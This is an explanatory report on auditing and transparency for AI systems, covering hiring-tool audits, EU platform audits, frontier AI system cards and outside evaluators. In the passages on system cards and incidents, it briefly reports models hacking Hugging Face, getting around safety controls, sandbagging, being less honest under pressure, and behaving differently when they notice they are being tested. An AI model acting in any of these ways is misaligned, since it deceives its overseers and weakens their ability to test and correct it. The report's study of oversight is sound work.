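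This is a real improvement on relying on a telephone line that misdirected calls, though much of the new activity concerns prices and subscriptions. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025. *NYC Council Introduction 919* (intro.nyc, 2026) describes a bill that would create an AI oversight office with an online complaints portal inside the DCWP, but the bill's summary refers to consumer protection laws and does not mention hiring. The bill was still in committee in June.

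Other states have borrowed only parts of New York's approach. According to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Connecticut's law, which starts in October 2027, requires employers to notify people about hiring tools but not to audit them. Legislators there also dropped a requirement to tell rejected candidates the main reasons for the decision. Illinois has made it a civil rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions. This prohibits the discrimination itself, which New York's audit law doesn't, but a rejected candidate may struggle to prove a breach without the kind of figures an audit contains.

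### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These rules cover roughly 25 services. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

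These companies must assess the risks their services pose, for example to children, elections and fundamental rights, and take steps to reduce them. At least once a year, each must pay an independent organisation to audit whether it has met its obligations. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It can sell the company unrelated services, such as tax advice, and can audit the same company for up to ten years in a row.

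The large accountancy firms have taken much of this work. In the first round, whose reports appeared in late 2024, EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists other EY reports, including those on YouTube, Google Search, Snapchat, Pinterest and Apple's App Store. EY has also long audited the financial accounts of Apple, Meta and Google's parent company. The Act allows a firm to do both kinds of audit, but EY would have a lot to lose by falling out with these companies.

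The auditor's overall opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", terms that *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes from the Act. Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to respond, and must justify rejecting any recommendation. Under the Commission's detailed rules, a negative conclusion about any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that formatted a report wrongly and one that did nothing to protect children could therefore receive the same opinion, and a reader has to read a long technical document to tell them apart.

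Some duties are easy to check. An auditor can open an app and see whether it offers a feed that isn't based on profiling the user, as the Act requires. It is much harder to judge whether a platform has done enough about risks to elections, since the Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures but gives no numbers. *Doing Audits Right?* concentrates on sampling and on the legal analysis of content. An auditor checking whether a platform removes illegal posts needs a fair sample of posts and somebody qualified to say which are illegal, because the platform's description of its own procedures can't settle the question.

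*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines first-round audit reports on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, including how the auditors checked the rules on recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see. It proposes strengthening these audits by testing the algorithms themselves. Journalists and researchers have done this with artificial accounts, recording what the system shows them, and an audit firm with the platform's cooperation could presumably do the same.

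### Moderation decisions and researchers' access

A platform user gets more from another part of the Act. When a platform removes her post, limits its reach or suspends her account, it must normally tell her why in a statement of reasons. The statement must cover which rule she broke, whether software detected the post or made the decision, and how she can object. She can complain to the platform and then take the case to an outside dispute body.

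Platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the Commission, which holds vast numbers of entries. Anyone can search or download them, and researchers can compare how often platforms say they rely on automation or which rules they cite. But the platforms fill in the entries themselves, and the database doesn't contain the posts, so nobody can tell from an entry whether the decision was right. The register entry for Avola, the Dutch welfare tool, has the same weakness.

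To check what platforms report, outsiders need data that the platforms hold. Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to get it. They can ask a platform for data that is already publicly accessible on its service, an option also open to researchers at non-profit organisations. For internal data, they must apply to a national regulator to become "vetted researchers". An applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and show that the data will be secure. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and the results must be free to read. Applications for internal data opened in October 2025.

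These conditions are reasonable for sensitive data about millions of people, but they exclude most of those people. Users who suspect a platform is hiding their posts would need to persuade a university, or a campaign group that does scientific research, to apply. The platform can still ask the regulator to change the request on grounds of security or trade secrets.

The two sides also disagree about what platforms have to provide. The Act never defines "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies have exploited this by interpreting the term as anonymised totals and ready-made datasets. These may suit a statistician counting posts but are of little use to someone studying how a platform's staff decide what to remove. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision finding a breach of the Act, partly because X had obstructed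 researchers' access to public data.

Researchers had easier access in some ways before the Act applied. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, writes that Twitter ended free academic access to its data in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following posts, a year later. The European scheme gives researchers who qualify a legal right to access, which is an important gain over access that companies could withdraw at will. Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS presented the scheme to search engine researchers at a conference in September 2026. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, summarises the verdict as helpful but not a perfect solution.

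### The people who do the auditing

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, was the first broad survey of algorithm auditing as an occupation. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or closely concerned algorithm audits, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They found no widely used standards, so it was hard to verify a company's claim that its system had been audited. They recommended evaluating and perhaps accrediting auditors, and directly involving the people a system is most likely to harm.

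New York's law makes audits compulsory and requires the auditor to be independent, but it doesn't require a licence or particular training. Gerchick and colleagues counted only 11 auditors, and three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports. In Europe, accountancy firms bring established professional routines, but these come from financial auditing. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicts that a mixture of traditional auditors, standards bodies and venture capital will shape the field, and warns researchers who call for more auditing to ask whose idea of auditing they mean.

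Employers usually rent their hiring software, so neither they nor the auditors they hire can normally inspect the model or its training data. Auditors told Groves and colleagues, whose research Gerchick and colleagues summarise, that they had trouble getting data and feared that less scrupulous competitors would select whatever made a client look good. The rules leave plenty of room for that. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

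Some firms sell software that does the required calculations. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe one such tool from their auditing company, Eticas.ai. They also criticise the law's coverage and the reliability of the data. They would profit from stricter rules, though independent researchers have made similar criticisms. If software can produce a compliant audit, employers will look for the cheapest one, and an auditor who insists on better evidence may lose the client.

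### A new expert class?

Some people fear that compulsory audits will create a class of experts who control what the public can know about AI. Auditors would have that power if they could decide what to examine, publish whatever they found and force a company to respond.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects and pays the auditor? | Usually the employer, sometimes the software company | The platform |
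| Who sets the questions? | The city prescribes the ratios; the auditor and client choose much of the data | The Act sets the duties; the platform supplies the benchmarks it uses to judge itself; the auditor chooses the tests |
| Who sees the full report? | The employer; the public gets a summary | The platform and regulators; the public may get a version with confidential parts removed |
| Who can demand a remedy? | The city, for a missing audit or notice, but not for a low ratio | The Commission, which can order changes and fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover |

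Auditors gain a steady income but not much power. They have some control over methods, and a firm that audits several platforms can influence what the whole industry regards as normal. But a client who dislikes an auditor can eventually hire another, and no auditor can order changes. The companies gain more, because they buy the expertise and can then point to the result. One software vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although Gerchick and colleagues found that the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

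Auditors in other industries have faced the same pressure. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues (2022) cite clear precedents of auditors being compromised because the organisations they examined had selected or paid them, and of clients hiding findings behind confidentiality agreements. The best evidence that selection matters comes from a two-year experiment with factory pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Under the existing system, each factory hired its own auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully,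 and the factories then polluted less.

The Gujarat auditors did this without different training or more public readers. Neither New York nor the EU has tried random assignment, although a city or the Commission could collect the same fees and choose the auditors itself. Such a system would be harder to run for AI because, unlike a pollution reading, a judgment that elections have "effective" protection can't be checked against a right answer. It would be easiest for measures like the impact ratio, which a second auditor could recalculate from the same data.

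Even if someone else paid for the audits, job seekers and platform users would still have no say in what the audits examine. When New York was writing its rules, the DCWP held roundtables with the audit industry, business groups and civil rights advocates. Gerchick and colleagues, describing research by Groves and colleagues, report that industry lobbying helped to shape the definition of a covered tool and to keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the audits. An older worker rejected by the software could have told the rule-makers that the ratios would miss age discrimination. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that the system should include audits by researchers and civil society alongside those that companies commission. The Digital Services Act requires auditors to list the outside parties they consulted, but an audit firm can give a platform a positive opinion without consulting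 any of its users.

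## Who can act on what the developers of the most capable AI models publish?

New York employers and Europe's largest platforms must hire outside auditors, but the companies that build the most capable AI models mostly choose which outsiders get access. These companies also publish hundreds of pages about their own systems, and a small group of evaluators, commentators and business customers can use much of this material. Ordinary users can act on the parts about products they can try, but the most serious safety claims depend on evidence that only the developer, its chosen evaluators and sometimes a regulator can see.

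### What developers publish

A developer normally publishes a system card with each major model. It also publishes a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it will test for and the protections each would require. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google have their own. Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report that covers all its models together and explains how it manages the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, also covers unreleased models.

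Incident disclosures follow no such schedule. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, later investigated the models' behaviour. By September Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human intentions as "low" instead of "very low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

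### One system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared on 1 September, and its contents list runs to page 210. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos is only for vetted people and organisations. The card has a four-page summary, but to follow even that, readers need to know what "sandbagging" is (a model deliberately doing badly on a test) and what a "saturated" evaluation is (one too easy to show further improvement).

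Some of the card would interest anyone. A parent could read the six pages on child safety, suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Anthropic also admits in the summary that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and that it was less honest under pressure. The benefit applicant would get little from the card even if her agency had built its scoring tool on Claude, because Anthropic tested the model, not the agency's tool.

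Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. How far an outsider can check the results depends on the claim:

| Claim in the card | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1's scores on public coding tests | Anyone with the skill to run the tests and money for access |
| Mythos 5.1's scores on the same tests | Vetted customers |
| Biology experts gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for how much it would help make a weapon | Anthropic and its panel, who used a version without the normal safeguards |
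| The model got around safety controls in under 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs | Anthropic, which holds the logs |
| AI had not doubled the pace of Anthropic's research | Anthropic, and any evaluator it allows to see internal data |

Outsiders can quickly check claims about a product. In July 2026, many users thought that the AI model Fable 5 had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts that an independent testing firm took a day to find that the model had not changed, but that a safeguard was passing the hardest tasks to a weaker one. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic published scores for both versions and noted that the safeguards had lowered its score on one coding test.

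Readers can also object to what a card discloses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, published on 9 June, originally described a safeguard that made the model less useful to people building competing AI systems, without their being told. Within an hour of the card being posted on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a reader in the thread, titled *System Card*, had quoted the passage. Two days later Anthropic revised the card to describe a safeguard that switched such requests to another Claude model, as the product's other safeguards did. The list of changes gives no reason, but the timing suggests that the complaints mattered. The people affected were AI developers, who could understand the passage and switch to another company's model.

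No published study appears to have measured who reads system cards or how much they understand. The best evidence comes from people who read the cards closely, such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews nearly every major one. In his review of the June card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he says that the card is 319 pages long and that he skipped parts of it. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, he advises confused readers to ask an AI model, and two of the three he suggests are Claude models. A chatbot can explain a term like "sandbagging", but asking Claude whether Anthropic's evidence is convincing is a poor substitute for independent advice.

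Careful readers can find gaps in a developer's reports that they cannot fill themselves. Anthropic tests whether its models notice that they are being tested, since a model that notices might behave better than usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43 per cent of the test conversations from one safety audit, Anthropic found signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the wording leaves unclear how common the problem is, and that Anthropic does little to estimate whether it made the model behave better or worse. This is a serious omission because the audit is part of the evidence that the model is safe, but cheema can only ask Anthropic to publish more.

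### Tools for looking inside a model

Anthropic got that 43 per cent figure with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings instead of its answers. Some of these tools are public. In 2025 Anthropic released software for tracing how a model arrives at an output, and Google DeepMind has published similar material for its Gemma models. The website Neuronpedia lets anyone explore some of the results without writing code.

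Nearly all known users of public interpretability tools are researchers, or students and hobbyists learning the subject. There is no well-documented case of a journalist, campaign group or affected person using one to challenge an AI system. One reason is that the tools need the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret, so cheema could not have repeated Anthropic's analysis. The output is also hard to interpret. Most of the machine learning practitioners Kaur and colleagues surveyed could not accurately describe a much simpler explanation chart.

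### Scores and grades

Independent groups have tried to summarise developers' disclosures in a score or grade, much as Los Angeles did with kitchen inspections. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each indicator satisfied. The indicators cover how a company builds its model, what it reveals about the model's abilities and risks, and how people use the model.

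AI companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency, down from 58 the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much companies' behaviour changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Seven companies submitted their own transparency reports, and the researchers had to compile the other six, including Anthropic's. The index also scored models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, which newer ones have since replaced.

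The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company could score well by describing a dangerous model in detail. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades safety. In its summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies, and Anthropic came top overall and led in five of six areas. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, notes that the same panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". A grade is easy to understand, and someone choosing a chatbot can use it immediately. But a customer who cares mainly about military use would have to read beyond the overall ranking.

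Non-specialists can also judge a company against a specific promise. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed a public agreement with California's attorney general. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, grades the company on how well it has kept that agreement. For example, OpenAI's non-profit foundation had a year to appoint a director who did not also sit on the company's board, and it did so about six weeks before the deadline. Confirming this takes no knowledge of AI, and few statements in a system card are as easy to check. OpenAI also answers to the attorney general, who has legal powers.

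### What the law makes public

Three sets of rules now cover the most capable models, and under each, some information goes to the public and some to the authorities. The card for Fable 5.1 refers to California's law and the EU's code, both of which Anthropic addresses in a separate compliance document.

| | Public | Authorities only | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises risk assessments and any outside evaluation | Reports of serious safety incidents; summaries of risks from models used inside the company | In force since January 2026 |
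| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework and model reports similar to California's | Incident reports, generally due within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The full framework, full model reports and reports of serious incidents | Voluntary since July 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026 |

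California's fullest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests, but the office must publish an anonymised summary of them each year from 2027.

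There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could help others do the same, and a developer might report an incident more frankly to an official than in public. But Californians are left with polished documents that companies write for publication, while the evidence of what went wrong goes to an office that will show them only a summary of its findings.

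These laws give ordinary people few powers. In California, members of the public can report a serious incident, but only the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Employees get more, because SB 53 protects those who report serious dangers. Employees may also be better placed than any outside reader to notice when a company's practices do not match its framework.

### Outside evaluators

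Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore lets outside evaluators see confidential material and publish their conclusions. In October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

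The terms of access determine how much an evaluator can find out and tell the public, and METR's have varied widely. For Mythos 5, released in June 2026, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without harder ones. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days of access, the model's scores on 212 tests, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic's summary of the Fable 5.1 card describes METR's findings as consistent with its own judgement that the risk from automated research was low. Such agreement is much weaker than an audit showing that Anthropic had followed its rules. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, METR stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

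Anthropic can also influence the text. METR (2026) discloses that it drafted the summary for Mythos 5.2 and approved the final version after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under a contract that let Anthropic veto publication or remove any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but if it had vetoed the review, readers would not have known the review existed.

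An evaluator with access to unpublished material can find faults that outsiders cannot. In *wunan's Shortform*, wunan doubted the productivity gains that staff had reported in an earlier card, because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2026), which had access to unpublished material when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It judged the report's own evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report depended substantially on evidence the public could not see.

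Governments have their own evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, including Mythos 5.2, and the United States has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both were set up without legal power to demand access to a model, so they have depended on agreements with developers. Both have classified knowledge that a non-profit lacks, which helps them assess weapons risks, but they publish only part of what they find. The European Commission has legal powers to evaluate models, though its officials must keep confidential information secret.

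### Proposals for independent audits

Some lawmakers wanted compulsory audits from the start. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. SB 53 requires developers only to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. The EU's code calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models but allows exceptions, for example if a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. In 2026, companies including Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

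Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, and colleagues made a more detailed proposal in January 2026. They want auditors to examine a company's security and internal decisions as well as its models, and to state how much confidence each audit justifies. At the lowest of their four levels, the auditor has limited time and access and relies partly on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could detect deliberate deception by the company. Stating the level would help readers tell a ten-day test from a thorough investigation, since both can be called "independent".

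The main objection, as with hiring and platform audits, is that auditors may come to depend on the company they audit. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press) reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, but that companies give it access and free use of their models. Accenture has a more obvious conflict because it and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

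METR's criticism of the February report is evidence against capture so far. But one non-profit's integrity is a weak basis for a system of oversight, especially when the company can withdraw that non-profit's access. A public body could assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

For the largest developers, which spend billions of dollars on computing, cost is a smaller obstacle than the shortage of qualified people. METR spent about 11 weeks analysing one company's data for one of its November reports, and developers now release models every few months. Auditing every release thoroughly would probably take more qualified people than exist outside the companies. Smaller developers would also struggle to afford such audits, which is a good reason to limit any requirement to the most capable models. Each outsider with deep access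 also adds a security risk, because the material would be valuable to competitors and spies.

### How a disputed claim reached the public

The most important recent test of these arrangements concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems build better AI systems, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic's framework therefore treats it as a warning sign if AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

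In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the company's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

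On 1 September Anthropic repeated in the Fable 5.1 card that it had not observed a sustained doubling caused by AI. A member of the public could only accept or doubt this, but METR was meanwhile interviewing staff and studying internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

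METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included an unusual warning that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say which of them depended on the removed evidence. Readers therefore knew how much they were taking on trust, which is more than a typical audit summary would have told them.

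The Associated Press reported the same day that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR attributed much of the speed-up to AI. Local broadcasters also carried the story, including a San Diego station that had Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) on its website. The headline contrasted the speed-up with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down. Millions of people could understand this story without reading a system card.

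The headline figure does not prove that Anthropic's claim was false, because progress can speed up for several reasons. For example, if progress became twice as fast and extra computing power alone would have made it 1.2 times as fast, AI would account for the remaining factor of about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives METR's estimate of the acceleration from AI as about 1.9, and possibly as high as 3. He accepts Anthropic's decisions on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misaligned behaviour. Under a heading that begins "We Are Being Gaslit Here", he disputes its decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research.

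"Gaslit" is too strong, since the central estimate in the private report was below two. But the estimate could easily have fallen on either side of the threshold, so it did not justify telling the public, without qualification, that the company had not reached it. Anthropic also chose the threshold, and updated it in the same August report.

The claim had passed from the company to METR, then to the press and commentators, in about three months, but there is no public sign that a regulator or legislature has acted on it. California bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could ask for the unredacted report. However, a company that had acted reasonably and in good faith would have a defence. A newspaper reader alarmed by the story could write to a legislator or stop using Claude, but neither would get her the missing evidence. No law obliges Anthropic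 to slow down if the factor turns out to be two.

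## Does relying on specialists give the public power or take it away?

When METR reported how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, newspaper readers learned something they could not have worked out themselves, and they had to take it on trust. Some scholars think disclosure that only specialists can use leaves ordinary people no better off and makes the systems they want to challenge look more legitimate. Others think people can control complicated things only by having specialists examine them on their behalf. Each view fits some arrangements, so the question is how to tell which view fits a given one.

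### The illusion of a remedy

The argument against relying on disclosure runs like this:

1. Information gives people power only if they can use it.
2. Most people affected by an AI system can neither interpret what its owner publishes nor act on it.
3. Publishing makes the owner look accountable anyway.
4. Therefore disclosure burdens individuals with a task they cannot perform, while protecting the system from criticism.

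Ananny and Crawford give the best-known defence of the first premise in *Seeing without knowing*. They object to the assumption that anyone who can see a system can also understand and govern it, and set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. One is that exposing a practice changes nothing if nobody has the power to stop it. Another is that looking inside a system reveals little about the people and institutions around it. A benefits agency could publish all the code for its scoring software without telling a refused applicant why it scores applicants at all. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) lists other things that code does not show, including who owns the data under the contract and how the agency plans to check that the system works.

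In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, the legal scholars Edwards and Veale made a similar argument about the GDPR. They feared that the search for a right to an explanation would encourage a "transparency fallacy", which they describe in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2017) as "an illusion of remedy". Privacy law already asked too much of the average person, who must notice a problem, make a request, interpret the reply and then complain, and a right to an explanation gives her another document to interpret.

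In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power extends the worry to specialists, arguing that auditors often examine an organisation's procedures and paperwork instead of its work, because paperwork is easier to check. Their certificate then reassures outsiders, although nobody has checked whether the organisation does its job well. The rights assessment of Avola, the Dutch welfare tool, is a small example, since the city completed it without counting the tool's errors.

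Experience with registers and access rights supports the first two premises. The third has less evidence, and the best example is in *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019). The British government let anyone explore the workings of its 2050 Calculator, a model of energy use and emissions. The developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, yet they felt that people had become less inclined to dispute the results. That is only their impression, and trusting an open model can be sensible if competent critics have examined it and would have spoken up about any problems, but not if everyone assumes that someone else has checked it.

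Even if all three premises are true, they do not show that people would be better off with less disclosure. Civio needed BOSCO's code, and the drivers' organisations needed Uber's data. Stanford CRFM cites Ananny and Crawford for a narrower point, that organisations often keep their bad practices unless a mass movement or a government puts pressure on them. Edwards and Veale want to keep individual rights but make more use of impact assessments and court review. They also call for agencies that would act for users. They argue well against leaving individuals to fend for themselves, but their proposed remedy would increase reliance on specialists.

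### Delegation and its weak point

The case for delegation also has three premises:

1. Nobody has the time or knowledge to examine every complicated system that affects her.
2. Specialists can examine these systems if they have access.
3. The public has enough control over the specialists to make them work on its behalf.
4. Therefore people gain power over complicated systems by delegating the scrutiny.

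People routinely rely on specialists to check things for them. Few train passengers could inspect a set of brakes, and most would rather have a good inspector than a copy of the maintenance records. Similarly, the members of the public whom BritainThinks consulted wanted full information about government algorithms published so that journalists and researchers could read it.

Delegation can also work where full publication would do harm. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed "qualified transparency", which limits who sees sensitive material, how much they see and when. A regulator might inspect a credit-scoring formula that competitors must not see. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to alleged trade secrets in the case of CK, the Austrian woman who was denied a phone contract.

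The philosopher Onora O'Neill defended a related idea, "intelligent accountability", in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. She wanted institutions to give an account of their work to people with enough time and experience to judge the evidence and report on it. She distrusted targets and blanket publicity, because people who know that everything they write will become public "may massage the truth".

Pasquale and O'Neill explain why specialists should do the examining, but neither idea guarantees the third premise, that the public can control the specialists. The whole argument depends on that premise. Kemper and Kolkman conclude that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, and they show that an expert audience is not always critical. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British government model of pensioners' incomes. The office was well qualified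 because it used the same type of model itself, but for the same reason it was unlikely to ask whether this was the right type to use.

Specialists can also understand a model less well than outsiders suppose. One of Pensim2's developers told the researchers that they had "no idea" how colleagues had arrived at some of the numbers in it. Kemper and Kolkman add that few people can build such models and fewer are willing to review them, so the public may not find anyone to scrutinize them on its behalf.

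Philosophers disagree about how well the public can judge experts. According to *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2025) hold that someone has expert authority only if the public regards her as an expert. The paper argues that non-experts are not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. That is probably true of most technical disagreements, but the public doesn't need to settle them to supervise auditors. People can find out who pays an auditor, whether it has published bad news about a client, and whether other specialists have been able to repeat its work.

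Intermediaries can do some of this supervising without being experts themselves. *Expert interviews good questioning and the epistemic duties of journalism* recommends that journalists ask experts to justify their claims and make the evidence accessible, rather than dispute technical points with them. Renske Leijten did much the same in the Dutch parliament when she questioned a minister about welfare algorithms. Such questions work better when several people ask them. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers*, which is about misinformation, argues that many human intermediaries who challenge one another are a better source of trustworthy information than a centralised system that treats AI as the superior judge.

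### The cost of making experts explain themselves

So far the worst charge against public disclosure has been that it achieves nothing and looks good. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that it can also make experts worse at their jobs:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts cannot grasp many of the experts' real reasons.
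3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer reasons that non-experts can grasp.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Some expert reasoning, such as the evaluation of a climate model, is fully written down but takes training to assess. Other expertise is hard to put into words. An experienced paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby is seriously ill from a combination of skin tone, movement and eye contact. If she could act only on reasons she could prove to an outsider, she would have to follow rules like a beginner.

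Nguyen describes several degrees of distortion. Experts may act as before and invent acceptable reasons afterwards, which was O'Neill's concern. They may rule out anything they cannot defend in public. At worst, they start pursuing the public measure for its own sake. When members of Congress complained that plays funded by the National Endowment for the Arts had sold too few tickets, the agency could not misreport sales, because box-office receipts were public. It could have chosen the best of the plays likely to sell reasonably well, or started choosing plays for their sales.

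A bad measure can make good work look like failure. The US State Department rated other countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would appear to be doing badly. New York's hiring audits have a milder version of this risk. Auditors of scoring tools must report the share of each group that scores above the median, even when employers use a higher cutoff to decide whom to interview.

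The same pressure may help explain why agencies buy scoring systems. Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter's account of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which chose its projects without cost-benefit analysis for over a century. The Corps adopted the technique after members of Congress repeatedly accused it of favouring some states, because a calculation was easier to defend than an engineer's judgement. A benefits agency might likewise find a score easier to defend than an experienced caseworker's opinion, even if the caseworker is right more often.

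In an interview with the Prindle Institute, Nguyen says that everybody is a non-expert about most things. A nuclear physicist is in the same position as anyone else when a doctor explains a diagnosis. The argument is therefore not a defence of experts against everyone else, though Nguyen admits that it sounds like one at first. Nguyen also accepts that transparency exposes corruption and bias, and that the public sometimes needs it badly enough to accept its drawbacks.

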